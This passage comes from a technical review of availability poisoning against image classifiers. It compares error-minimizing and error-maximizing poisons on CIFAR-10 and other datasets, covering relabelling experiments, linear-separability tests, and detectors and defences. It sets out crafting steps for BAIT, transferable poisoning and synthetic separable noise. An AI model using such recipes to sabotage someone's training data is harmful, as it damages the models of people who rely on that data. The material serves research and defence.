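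As the augmentation for AUE grew stronger, the alignment gap rose from 0.14 to 0.27, the uniformity gap rose from 0.07 to 0.34, and SimCLR's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 52.4%. Across 16 poisons, accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap. These correlations mostly reflect a split between ten poisons that barely work on SimCLR and six that do work. Within the six, the uniformity gap predicts accuracy poorly. Self-ensemble protection has the smallest gap but the second-lowest accuracy.

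However, the features remain partly useful. With AUE, AAP and the original error-maximizing poison, accuracy recovers when the victim trains the linear classifier on clean images instead. Much of the damage therefore comes from how the classifier uses the features. Mixing a few clean images with the poisoned ones also helps. When 95% of the images were poisoned, SimCLR reached 69.7% accuracy with AUE and 76.8% with class-targeted AAP.

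Crafting took 2.7 hours for AUE and 2.2 hours for AAP on one RTX 3090. By the earlier count of passes over the data, AUE needs 60 × (1 + 5) = 360 and AAP needs 40 + 250 = 290, which matches the ratio of the two times. Error-minimizing noise usually takes less compute to craft, but in this design it takes more. Both methods are still much faster than the attacks that optimize a contrastive loss directly, which took 8.5 to 48 hours on the same card.

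### Combining the two objectives

Error minimization also has a contrastive form, called contrastive poisoning, in which the noise and the crafting model both lower the contrastive loss. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, combine it with the class-targeted error-maximizing attack. They start with a frozen classifier trained on clean images, then repeat three steps for 250 epochs:

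1. Take one PGD step per image toward the wrong class, using the frozen classifier.
2. Train a separate contrastive network on the noisy images.
3. Take five PGD steps per image that lower the contrastive network's loss.

Transferable poisoning was tested on CIFAR-10 against five victim training methods. These included supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to decide which images should match, and FixMatch, which trains on 4,000 labelled images and on its own confident predictions for the rest.

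| Poison | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | FixMatch | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.59 | 94.75 | 95.08 | 90.59 | 91.18 |
| Error-minimizing | 26.21 | 86.80 | 32.24 | 87.64 | 87.88 |
| Error-maximizing | 6.94 | 19.39 | 25.33 | 56.76 | 60.29 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 93.44 | 93.83 | 94.81 | 29.35 | 33.21 |
| Transferable poisoning | 8.98 | 30.85 | 32.60 | 17.14 | 28.39 |
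| Same, with error-minimizing steps in place of error-maximizing ones | 51.44 | 32.24 | 94.66 | 24.54 | 34.50 |

Transferable poisoning combines the error-maximizing poison with contrastive poisoning. It is stronger than either poison alone against SimSiam and SimCLR, but the error-maximizing poison alone is stronger against the other three training methods. The combination helps most against a victim who tries all five methods and keeps the best model. That victim reaches 32.60% accuracy with transferable poisoning, 60.29% with the error-maximizing poison, and 94.81% with contrastive poisoning.

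Replacing the error-maximizing steps with error-minimizing ones makes the combination much weaker under supervised training and useless against FixMatch. Liu and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since error-maximizing and contrastive noise both have fine texture, whereas ordinary error-minimizing noise is smoother and interferes with the contrastive noise. The result fits this explanation, but they did not vary frequency separately from the objective. Alternating between the objectives also matters. When they made the error-maximizing and contrastive noise separately, added them and clipped the sum to the budget, FixMatch still reached 94.72% accuracy.

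Transferable poisoning's advantage over error maximization alone may be smaller than these five victims suggest. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, it reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 31.4%, but BYOL still reached 61.8%, compared with 53.0% under the original class-targeted poison. Class-targeted AAP kept all four contrastive algorithms at or below 43.3% and took 2.2 hours to craft, compared with 16 for transferable poisoning.

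### Victims that start from pretrained weights

Many practitioners start with a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own images. Li and colleagues, who designed the BAIT poison, tested error-minimizing noise and several related poisons in this setting, but no error-maximizing poison. They used a ResNet-18 as the victim model and fine-tuned all its layers in the pretrained runs.

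| Poison | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | not given | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42 | 61.82 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18 | 74.46 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

With pretrained weights, error-minimizing noise has almost no effect on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy by about 22 points, less than a third of the drop it causes in a network trained from scratch. It still works fairly well on SVHN, perhaps because ImageNet features are less useful for house numbers.

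The from-scratch figure of 16.42% is identical to Huang and colleagues' published class-wise result, so the first two columns probably come from different training set-ups. The pretrained victim also used a small learning rate of 0.001. This could account for some of the recovery, since Zhu, Yu and Gao found higher peak accuracy with smaller learning rates.

Li and colleagues argue that a pretrained network already has features linking the picture to its label, so it does not need to rely on the noise. As they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on the poisoned data fell steadily. In the fully pretrained network, training and clean test accuracy rose together, and the weights changed about as much as they did on clean data. These results support the explanation better than the comparison with the 2021 figure does.

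### How BAIT overrides the picture

In ordinary error-minimizing noise, the picture and the noise both point to the correct label, so the noise never has to outweigh the picture. BAIT makes them conflict during crafting. For an image x of class a, and class-wise noise δ(a) and δ(b), the objective is to

minimize over δ: the average of L(f(x + δ(b); θ), b), with b ≠ a,

where θ = the weights that minimize the average of L(f(x + δ(a); θ), a).

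The crafting model starts from ImageNet weights, and a second network generates the noise, which the poisoner averages within each class. Each round has three steps:

1. Copy the crafting model and train the copy for one step on images with their own class's noise and correct labels.
2. Put another class's noise on each image, and adjust the noise so that the copy predicts that other class.
3. Train the crafting model itself for one step on images with their own class's updated noise and correct labels.

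In the first stage, the other class is the wrong class to which the model assigns the highest probability. It is a random class in the second stage and the least likely class in the third. Using only the first stage gave 23.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the second gave 20.60%, and using all three gave 14.40%. Each stage lasts 30 epochs, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from longer optimization.

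BAIT's noise step resembles the class-targeted error-maximizing attack because it lowers the loss on a label that is wrong for the image. But in the released data, only images of class b contain δ(b), and they are labeled b, so the noise indicates the correct label, as in error-minimizing noise.

BAIT's new objective seems to matter more than pretrained weights. Crafting ordinary error-minimizing noise with a pretrained model lowered the victim's accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84% on CIFAR-10, though it lowered accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-100. Under BAIT, the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 22.83% when the crafting model started from random weights, close to the 20.77% with pretrained weights. Very strong JPEG compression still restores accuracy under BAIT to 68.08% on CIFAR-10.

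### Frozen layers and the missing comparison

A victim can also freeze some pretrained layers and train only the rest. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 18.47% after training from scratch, 43.15% with the last two blocks frozen and 64.93% with the first two frozen. Li and colleagues likewise found that freezing early layers helped the victim more than freezing late ones.

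Wang and colleagues propose that a pretrained model's early layers filter out the noise. Pretraining tunes these layers to natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies, while the noise has relatively more energy at middle and high frequencies. To counter this, they constrain the model that crafts the noise so that correlations among its early features on noisy images match those of a reference network on clean images. For a model with ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, the resulting noise held accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

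They discuss the error-maximizing poison but did not test it. If frozen layers filter noise by frequency, they should filter this poison even more, because its texture is finer. Liu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a pretrained vision transformer, and its accuracy was 97.36% with clean images and 15.46% with the error-maximizing poison. Noise containing features of a real class may pass through a pretrained network because the network already responds to such features.

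That experiment does not include ordinary error-minimizing noise, and its result may not extend to full fine-tuning. Another poison, transferable unlearnable examples, adds a label-based term to contrastive error minimization. It held the same transformer to 20.31% accuracy, but Li and colleagues report that vision transformers trained on it exceeded 90% when all their layers were fine-tuned. The error-maximizing poison might also lose its effect under full fine-tuning, but none of these studies tests this.

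## What a poisoned model has learned: the relabelling experiments

The two 2021 papers give different explanations for why a poisoned network fails on clean images. Huang and colleagues argue that the low loss leaves "nothing" to learn from an image, so the network ignores the image's content. Fowl and colleagues attribute the failure to the perturbation, arguing that pushing a dog picture toward "cat" adds patterns that really help to recognize cats. The picture keeps the label "dog", so the network learns to associate cat patterns with dogs.

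If a poisoned network has learned nothing from the pictures themselves, its predictions on clean CIFAR-10 images should be unrelated to their content, so accuracy should be about 10%. Its errors should show no pattern related to the attack, and its internal features should be of little use. If it has instead learned real features under the wrong labels, its errors should be systematic, and correcting the labels should restore much of the lost accuracy.

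### Mistakes that follow the attack

Fowl and colleagues first checked that the victim learns the poisoned images. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations. It did no better on these clean originals than on new test images. The other four victims fitted at least 99.94% of the poisoned images and classified between 6% and 11% of the originals correctly. Clean images are in effect adversarial examples for such a network, since a change of at most 8/255 separates an image it classifies correctly from one it gets wrong.

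A ResNet-18 trained on images with random noise of the same size as the poison still reached 90.52% accuracy on clean test images, so making images slightly unlike natural ones is not enough to cause the failure.

The class-targeted poison allows a sharper test because its rule determines in advance which mistakes to expect. The published rule pushes airplanes toward "cat", so the victim should classify clean cats as airplanes. Fowl and colleagues compared the crafting network's predictions on poisoned images with the victim's predictions on clean ones, and report that the two networks confuse exactly the same pairs of classes. They explain the pattern using dogs pushed toward "cat", which would make the victim classify clean cats as dogs, but the published rule shifts labels by three classes and does not produce that pair. They show the result only as heatmaps and do not give the share of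 mistakes that follow the rule.

The same account may explain why the untargeted poison was so much weaker on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues found that an untargeted attack can push images from many classes toward the same few wrong ones. If pictures from dozens of classes all carry ostrich patterns, those patterns do not help predict any one label, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn them.

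### Training on the wrong labels

To test the idea directly, Fowl and colleagues left the poisoned images unchanged but gave each one the label that the crafting network predicted for it, then trained new victim networks. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. Soft labels contain the crafting network's probability for every class instead of a single predicted class.

| Training images and labels | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
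|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poisoned, original labels | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| poisoned, crafting network's labels | 74.95 | 78.98 | 77.72 | 78.55 | 74.33 |
| poisoned, crafting network's soft labels | 75.88 | 75.69 | 73.57 | 70.26 | 69.46 |
| house numbers (SVHN), crafting network's labels | 31.13 | 30.19 | 40.71 | 40.31 | 34.18 |

Changing only the labels raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25% to 78.98%. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* describes relabelled training as almost as good as training on clean images, which is generous, since clean training gives 94.56%. Some shortfall is expected, because training on an image of a dog labelled "cat" still teaches the network something false.

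The relabelling method comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found that networks trained on such "mislabelled" images classify natural ones surprisingly well. They attribute this to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in real data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. An error-maximizing poison supplies those features under the wrong label.

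The last row of the table is a control. The crafting network's labels also reflect where it draws the boundaries between classes, and a new network might copy those boundaries even if the perturbations held no useful features. To test this, Fowl and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 crafting network to label photographs of house numbers. Victims trained on these reached 30% to 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the labels do pass on some information. House numbers are less varied than CIFAR-10 pictures, so they may pass on less of it. But to explain the relabelling result alone, this information would have to raise accuracy above chance by two to three times as much as it did here.

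*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues without non-robust features. In this model, natural images lie close to a surface in the space of all possible images. Training places the decision boundary a small distance ε below the surface at pictures of cats and ε above it at pictures of guacamole. An attack moves a cat picture down by 2ε, just across the boundary. If a second network trains on the moved pictures with their new labels, its boundary settles roughly where the first one was, so the clean pictures fall on the correct side. By the same reasoning, training with the original labels would put the clean pictures on the wrong side, as the poison does. The relabelling results are therefore not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right.

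Fowl and colleagues' missing-class experiment is harder to explain by geometry. They relabelled the class-targeted poison and removed every picture of a cat from the training set, so the only images labelled "cat" were airplanes perturbed toward "cat". The network could still recognize clean cats. Since no cat pictures could have shaped the decision boundary, the perturbations on the airplanes apparently contained something that real cats share.

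Removing the cat pictures also removed the label "frog", because the attack pushes cats toward "frog". The network failed on clean frogs and tended to classify them as trucks, the label that perturbed frog pictures had in training, so it had also learned from the visible frogs. Possibly, visible content and perturbation compete, and the visible content determines the answer when no perturbation has taught the network the class in question.

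### The same questions for error-minimizing noise

Nobody appears to have published a relabelling or missing-class test for error-minimizing noise. The crafting network already predicts the correct label for more than 99% of the images with sample-wise noise, so the original relabelling test, which uses that network's predictions, would change almost no labels. A more informative test would use labels from a network trained on clean images, to see whether the noise contains features of any real class.

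In a different test, Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a ResNet-18 on images with sample-wise error-minimizing noise, then added the noise made for one image to a clean image of another class. The network predicted the noise's class 99.91% of the time and the picture's class 0.00% of the time. Given only the noise, it predicted the noise's class 99.98% of the time. It still did so at least 84.84% of the time after they added random changes of up to 32/255, four times the size of the noise.

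The network has therefore learned a great deal, and "nothing to learn" can be true only of the pictures. This fits Huang and colleagues' other explanation, that the network learns to map the noise to the label. They also state that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label, but the optimization evidently creates one.

Zhu, Yu and Gao did not include an error-maximizing poison in this test. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Huang and colleagues used class-wise noise as a backdoor trigger. They trained networks with noise on different fractions of the training images, added the noise of a randomly chosen wrong class to clean test images, and counted how often the network predicted that class. Error-maximizing noise produced that prediction more than 75% of the time when it was on 20% of the training images. Error-minimizing noise had to be on at least 80% of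 them to reach a similar rate.

Networks can learn to respond to either kind of noise, but they need far fewer images to learn the error-maximizing kind. Huang and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on this noise because its error is high. But the comparison covers only class-wise noise, while Fowl and colleagues' poison gives every image its own perturbation.

### Accuracy below chance

Clean test accuracy is an easier way to detect wrong-label learning. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its 10 classes, so a network whose answers are unrelated to the true class scores 10% on average, whichever answers it favours. The standard error is about 0.3 points. Fowl and colleagues report 6.25%, about twelve standard errors below that average, so the network's answers must be systematically wrong.

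Error-maximizing poisons have produced clear cases of below-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhu, Yu and Gao got 7.19% and *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports 7.96%, both with a ResNet-18. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise gave 10.09% and 24.56% in the same two papers.

Many error-maximizing poisons don't show this sign, though, because accuracy stays above chance. Zhu and colleagues measured 11.21% accuracy with one in 2026. Ye, Su and Qian measured 29.85% in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), slightly higher than their 26.52% for error-minimizing noise. The result also depends on the architecture. The poison that left Zhu, Yu and Gao's ResNet-18 below chance left their DenseNet-121 and vision transformer far above it. Accuracy alone can't show whether those two networks learned correct features alongside the mislabelled ones or made little use of the perturbations.

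Accuracy near 10% is even weaker evidence that a network has ignored the pictures, because a mix of correct and mislabelled features could also produce it. Most results for error-minimizing noise are well above 10% anyway, so those networks must have learned something from the pictures. On SVHN, whose classes differ in size, a network that always predicted the rarest digit would score about 6%. The 7.66% that a ResNet-50 scored there after training with Huang and colleagues' noise therefore need not mean that it learned wrong labels.

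A confusion matrix would be more informative than a single accuracy figure. If a victim model scores 30% and most of its mistakes follow the attack's rule, it has learned mislabelled features. Scattered mistakes would suggest that the low accuracy has another cause.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features computed by the earlier layers into class scores. If a poisoned network has learned useful features but maps them to the wrong labels, replacing this layer should restore much of its accuracy. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues tested this with deep feature reweighting.

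1. Train a network on poisoned images for 60 epochs and save it after each one.
2. Freeze all the layers of a saved network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with correct labels.
4. Measure clean test accuracy, repeat for every saved network, and report the best result.

They applied the same procedure to networks with random, untrained weights as a baseline. All figures are in percent.

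| Feature layers trained on | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random weights) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| error-maximizing poison, class-targeted | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

The features from the error-maximizing poison were far more useful on all four architectures. With the ResNet-18, they kept improving throughout training while the network's ordinary test accuracy fell below chance. Fowl and colleagues' account predicts this, since the earlier layers learn real class features and the last layer associates them with the wrong labels.

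Random class-wise noise also allowed a recovery to 66.79%, but only from networks saved in the first few epochs. After that, training on the noise overwrote the useful features.

With error-minimizing noise, the ResNet-18's features were hardly better than random ones, and on GoogLeNet they were clearly worse. This result is consistent with both versions of Huang and colleagues' account, because a network that had barely changed and one that had learned only the noise could both have features of about this quality. The experiment in which Zhu, Yu and Gao moved the noise to other pictures favours the second version.

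The gap between the families is also large on other datasets. On SVHN, retraining reached 87.06% with the error-maximizing poison and 26.76% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise, compared with 32.05% for random weights. In the same order, the figures were 44.37%, 16.12% and 8.13% on CIFAR-100, and 20.22%, 8.44% and 3.64% on the 100-class ImageNet subset, but on ImageNet the error-minimizing noise had twice the budget.

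Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also argue that every poisoned network learned something useful, because each had a lower test loss after retraining than the random network. This evidence is weak because the random network's loss of 2.379 was worse than the 2.303 of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. Its new last layer was evidently overconfident, so the poisoned networks' lower losses may only mean that they were less overconfident.

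The recovery is also not a practical way for a victim to get around the poison, because a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on half as many clean CIFAR-10 images does better.

### How much of the network keeps learning

Ye and colleagues examined the training process itself. For each layer l, they searched for the small change v in its weights that alters the training loss the most, while holding the other layers fixed:

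sharpness-aware learnability = the maximum over v, ‖v‖ ≤ 0.05, of | L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ) |

A low value means the loss is nearly flat around the current weights, so further updates do little. Ye and colleagues count parameters above a threshold as learnable, and they take the threshold from a network trained on clean data. Their unlearnable distance is the average count for the poisoned network divided by the average for the clean one.

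On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the ratio was 0.187 for error-minimizing noise and 1.639 for the error-maximizing poison. The low ratio for error-minimizing noise supports a limited form of the "nothing to learn" account, since little is left to learn once the network has fitted the noise. With the error-maximizing poison, the loss stays sensitive to the weights throughout training. Ye and colleagues interpret this as "continuously learning erroneous features" and conclude that the poison does not produce true unlearnable examples. Their measure does not show what the features are, so calling them "erroneous" requires other evidence, such as the relabelling experiments.

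In the published ratios for other architectures, every count in the error-maximizing column seems to have been divided by the clean count for ResNet-18, apparently by mistake. With those ratios, the order of the two families appears to reverse on a vision transformer, with 1.573 for error-minimizing noise and 0.584 for the error-maximizing poison. The last column below uses each architecture's own clean count instead.

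| Victim | Clean count | Error-minimizing count | Error-maximizing count | Error-minimizing ratio | Error-maximizing ratio, published | Error-maximizing ratio, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.32 | 0.62 | 5.44 | 0.187 | 1.639 | 1.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 4.17 | 0.364 | 1.256 | 6.04 |
| SENet-18 | 3.21 | 0.97 | 5.36 | 0.302 | 1.614 | 1.67 |
| ViT | 1.15 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.573 | 0.584 | 1.69 |

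After this correction, the error-maximizing poison has the higher ratio on all four architectures, but the two families are almost level on the transformer.

Accuracy can hide differences between the two poisons, most clearly on the ImageNet subset. Both left the victim with 1.20% accuracy, close to the 1% expected from guessing, but the ratio was 0.011 for error-minimizing noise and 2.269 for the error-maximizing poison.

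The ratio does not reliably identify either family, though. For robust error-minimizing noise, the ratio was 0.464 on CIFAR-10, 1.000 on CIFAR-100 and 1.280 on the ImageNet subset. It also does not track useful learning. Adversarial training lowered it from 0.187 to 0.120 for ordinary error-minimizing noise, even though this defence restores most of the clean test accuracy.

Ye and colleagues also trained networks on several tasks at once, using Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for scene type, keypoints, depth and segmentation. Error-minimizing noise did little harm in this setting, even to scene classification. The images had therefore kept some of their training value, and the noise's effect seems to depend on a single set of class labels that the network can predict from the noise.

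## Is there one shared mechanism? The linear separability tests

The two families leave different features in a trained network, but they could still lower its accuracy in the same way. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed one explanation for both in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They found that a very simple model can predict an image's label from its perturbation alone, and they argue that a deep network learns this easy pattern instead of what the picture shows. Such a pattern, called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not in clean test data.

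### Fitting simple models to the noise

Yu and colleagues made both kinds of poison for CIFAR-10 with the original groups' code. They then trained two simple models on the perturbations alone, giving each perturbation the label of its image. The linear model computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values. If it classifies every perturbation correctly, the perturbations are linearly separable. The table gives training accuracy in percent.

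| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| error-minimizing noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| error-maximizing noise, class-targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| error-maximizing noise, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |

The perturbations must contain a consistent signal for each class, even though every image has its own perturbation. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can usually fit random two-way labels on only about 6,000 points, so the number of inputs does not explain a perfect score on 50,000 perturbations.

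For the class-targeted poison, the signal is the target class, which is the same for every image with a given label. An untargeted attack has no fixed target class for each label, which probably explains its lower result of 91.5%. For error-minimizing noise, PGD strengthens whatever patterns the crafting model already associates with the label, and the same model is used for every image.

The crafting networks use ReLU units, which make a network's output a piecewise linear function of its input, and this might have made the noise linearly separable. Yu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with smooth tanh units and got almost the same scores, 92.7% for the untargeted attack and 100% for the other two.

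### Synthetic separable noise

To find out whether separable noise is enough to poison a network, Yu and colleagues made some without a crafting model:

1. Assign each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, and draw one random point near that corner for every image in the class.
2. Spread each of the point's values over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and arrange the patches into a picture.
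3. Scale the result down and add it to the image.

Generating this noise takes less than three seconds. The noise lowered a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 13.54%, between the published figures for the two original poisons. It also worked on other networks, though a VGG-11 still reached 28.3%. The ResNet-18 reached 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on the 100-class ImageNet subset.

To work as a poison, linearly separable noise also has to survive the victim's augmentation. Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient, but their own ablation contradicts this. When they left out the patches and gave every pixel its own value, the noise was still separable, but victims trained with random crops and flips kept high test accuracy. Large patches survive augmentation because a small shift barely changes them.

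Even with that correction, the experiment shows only that separable noise can make a network fail. Error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise could both be separable and still do some of their damage through another property.

### A worked example with two classes

A small calculation, not taken from any of the papers, shows how little we can infer about the damage from separability. Each "image" has 2,600 independent coordinates with variance 1, and its label y is +1 or −1. In clean data, 100 informative coordinates have mean 0.2y and the other 2,500 have mean 0. The poisoner can shift each coordinate by up to ε = 0.3.

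The classifier's weights w are the means of class +1 in the training data, with so much data that sampling error vanishes. It predicts the sign of w · x. If μ is the clean mean of class +1, accuracy on clean data is

Φ(m / s), where m = Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ and s = √(Σⱼ wⱼ²),

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Training data | Informative means | Empty means | m | s | Clean accuracy (%) |
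|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.2y | 0 | 4 | 2 | 97.7 |
| loss maximized against the clean model | −0.1y | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| loss minimized along the empty coordinates | 0.2y | 0.3y | 4 | 15.1 | 60.4 |
| loss minimized against the frozen clean model | 0.5y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 97.7 |

Maximizing the loss shifts each informative coordinate by −0.3y, which reverses its relationship to the label. The victim learns the right coordinates with the wrong sign and misclassifies almost every clean image.

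Minimizing error along the empty coordinates doesn't change the informative ones. The victim model still gives those the correct weights, but it gives larger weights to 2,500 coordinates that contain only random variation in clean data. This variation outweighs the useful signal, and accuracy falls most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing.

The last poison lowers the same kind of loss but does no harm. The frozen clean model has no weight on the empty coordinates, so the attack only strengthens the informative ones, and the victim's weights grow without changing direction.

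The sign of any shifted coordinate is enough to determine the label, so a separability test would give 100% for all three noises, even though the victims' accuracy ranges from 2.3% to 97.7%.

The result in the third row hardly depends on the assumption that the poisoner uses only empty coordinates. If the crafting model has random weights, their signs are random too, so a full-sized step to lower its loss moves about half the informative coordinates to 0.5y, the other half to −0.1y, and every empty coordinate to 0.3y or −0.3y. The victim then reaches 60.2%. In this example, the state of the crafting model matters more than the sign of the loss.

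Reversing the labels raises accuracy from 2.3% to 97.7% for the maximized noise, much as relabelling restored accuracy for models trained on the real error-maximizing poison. Reversing the labels lowers accuracy from 60.4% to 39.6% for the noise along the empty coordinates.

### Where real networks differ

Hypocritical perturbations, the real counterpart of the last row, do some harm, leaving a ResNet-18 at 61.35% accuracy in experiments by Tao and colleagues. Their toy problem suggests that this happens because real features differ in strength and the noise exaggerates the weak ones. In the example above, the informative coordinates are all equally strong, so strengthening them has no effect.

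A linear model also has the same gradient direction for every image of a class, whereas a deep network's gradient depends on the image. Sample-wise and class-wise noise are therefore identical in the linear example but can differ greatly for deep networks. When Tao and colleagues used one shared hypocritical perturbation per class, accuracy fell to 13.58%, close to the 10.12% for random class-wise noise. The shared perturbation still lowers the frozen model's loss on the correct label, but it also gives each class a fixed pattern that clean images lack.

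With only two classes, the example cannot distinguish untargeted from class-targeted attacks either, because there is only one wrong class.

Adversarial training also helps show what hypocritical noise contains. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, the poisoner crafted the noise with a slightly robust model, and the victim trained adversarially at a radius of 8/255. The victim's accuracy on clean test images rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, but its accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 50.63% to 37.61%. Ordinary error-minimizing noise changed neither figure by more than two points. Although both kinds of noise lower the loss on the correct label, these results suggest that hypocritical noise strengthens fragile features that really predict the class, while error-minimizing noise mostly contains something else.

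### Noise that a linear model cannot fit

Autoregressive noise, in which each value is a weighted sum of its neighbours, poisons well without being linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fill the first two rows and columns of each colour channel with random values, then compute the rest with a sliding 3 by 3 window:

xₜ = β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂ + … + β₈xₜ₋₈

The weights β are fixed for each class and channel, but the random starting values differ from image to image. At the end, the poisoner crops off the starting values and scales the noise.

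*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* repeated the linear test on a wider set of poisons. A linear model fitted essentially all the error-maximizing and error-minimizing perturbations, as well as those from every other method except the autoregressive one. It fitted only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive poison reached only 13.77% clean test accuracy.

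A linear model fails here because it cannot identify the class from any single pixel; the class determines only how neighbouring values relate. A filter with a class's weights β and a final −1 outputs zero wherever the noise follows that class's rule, so a small convolutional network can classify the noise by checking which filter outputs zero. A linear model cannot do this because it cannot treat positive and negative responses alike.

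Linear separability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a poison to work. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* suggests simplicity as a better description, but what counts as simple depends on the network. For example, a convolutional network easily learns patterns in neighbouring pixels that are hard for a linear model to learn.

### Theorems and detection with simple networks

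A victim sees the perturbations only as part of the poisoned images. Zhu, Yu and Gao therefore studied whether the poisoned images themselves are linearly separable. Their first theorem covers random class-wise noise in which every value is +ε or −ε with equal probability. For N images with d values each and C classes, the poisoned set is linearly separable with probability at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

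The classifier can use the noise patterns as its weights. A pattern's dot product with itself is dε², while the terms in its dot product with another pattern tend to cancel.

The guarantee is meaningless for CIFAR-10, because with N = 50,000, C = 10, d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the lower bound on the probability is about −845,000. At the same N, C and ε, the bound rises above zero only when d exceeds about 253,000, the size of a colour image roughly 290 pixels square. Even so, a linear classifier with these weights classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images correctly. A second theorem covers noise made of k uniform regions and replaces d with k, which makes the bound even weaker. Neither theorem covers error-minimizing or error-maximizing noise, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

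Zhu, Yu and Gao used this idea to build a detector. The victim trains a simple model on a suspicious dataset and treats it as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy of the linear model, then of a two-layer network.

| Dataset | Clean images | Error-minimizing, sample-wise | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.53 / 57.33 | 99.99 / 99.77 | 82.48 / 97.52 |
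| CIFAR-100 | 31.71 / 26.52 | 99.37 / 83.94 | 37.41 / 83.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 49.38 / 7.24 | 99.93 / 97.21 | 63.89 / 97.32 |

The two families no longer look alike. Images with error-minimizing noise are almost perfectly linearly separable on all three datasets, but images with error-maximizing noise are not, and on CIFAR-100 they are barely easier for a linear model than clean images. The worked example gives the same order. A linear classifier gets practically all the images right when the noise lies along the empty coordinates, but only 84.1% with the maximized noise, which points in the opposite direction to the original signal and partly cancels it.

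A two-layer network detects both error-maximizing and error-minimizing poisons on every dataset. But with the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning, it fits only 27.28% of CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise, about the same as the 27.41% for clean images, so the detector works best without those augmentations.

A second detector changes the brightness instead. The victim subtracts half the full colour range from every training image, trains a ResNet-18, and tests it on held-out images without the change. Accuracy is 49.08% on clean data, 97.85% with error-minimizing noise and 99.96% with error-maximizing noise. So with both kinds of noise, the network learns a signal that survives a shift far larger than the perturbation budget. This is better evidence of a common shortcut than the linear fit, because the test uses a deep network and the complete poisoned images.

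Zhu, Yu and Gao also use separability to explain when adversarial training fails. They prove that if noise of size ε can make a dataset linearly separable, a poison of size ε + r can keep it separable after any further change of up to r. In their tests, a linear model could fit 99.87% of CIFAR-10 images after error-minimizing noise of 4/255 was added, so a poison of 8/255 should withstand adversarial training at a radius of nearly 4/255. Ordinary error-minimizing noise of 8/255 did not withstand it, and the victim recovered to 69.92% accuracy at that radius. The original method therefore does not produce the resistant poison that the theorem shows is possible.

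### Removing what a linear model finds

If the linear signal causes the damage, removing it should restore accuracy. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* tests this with orthogonal projection. The victim trains a linear model on the poisoned images and computes a matrix Q whose ten perpendicular columns span the same directions as the model's weights. It then replaces each image x with

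x − QQᵀx

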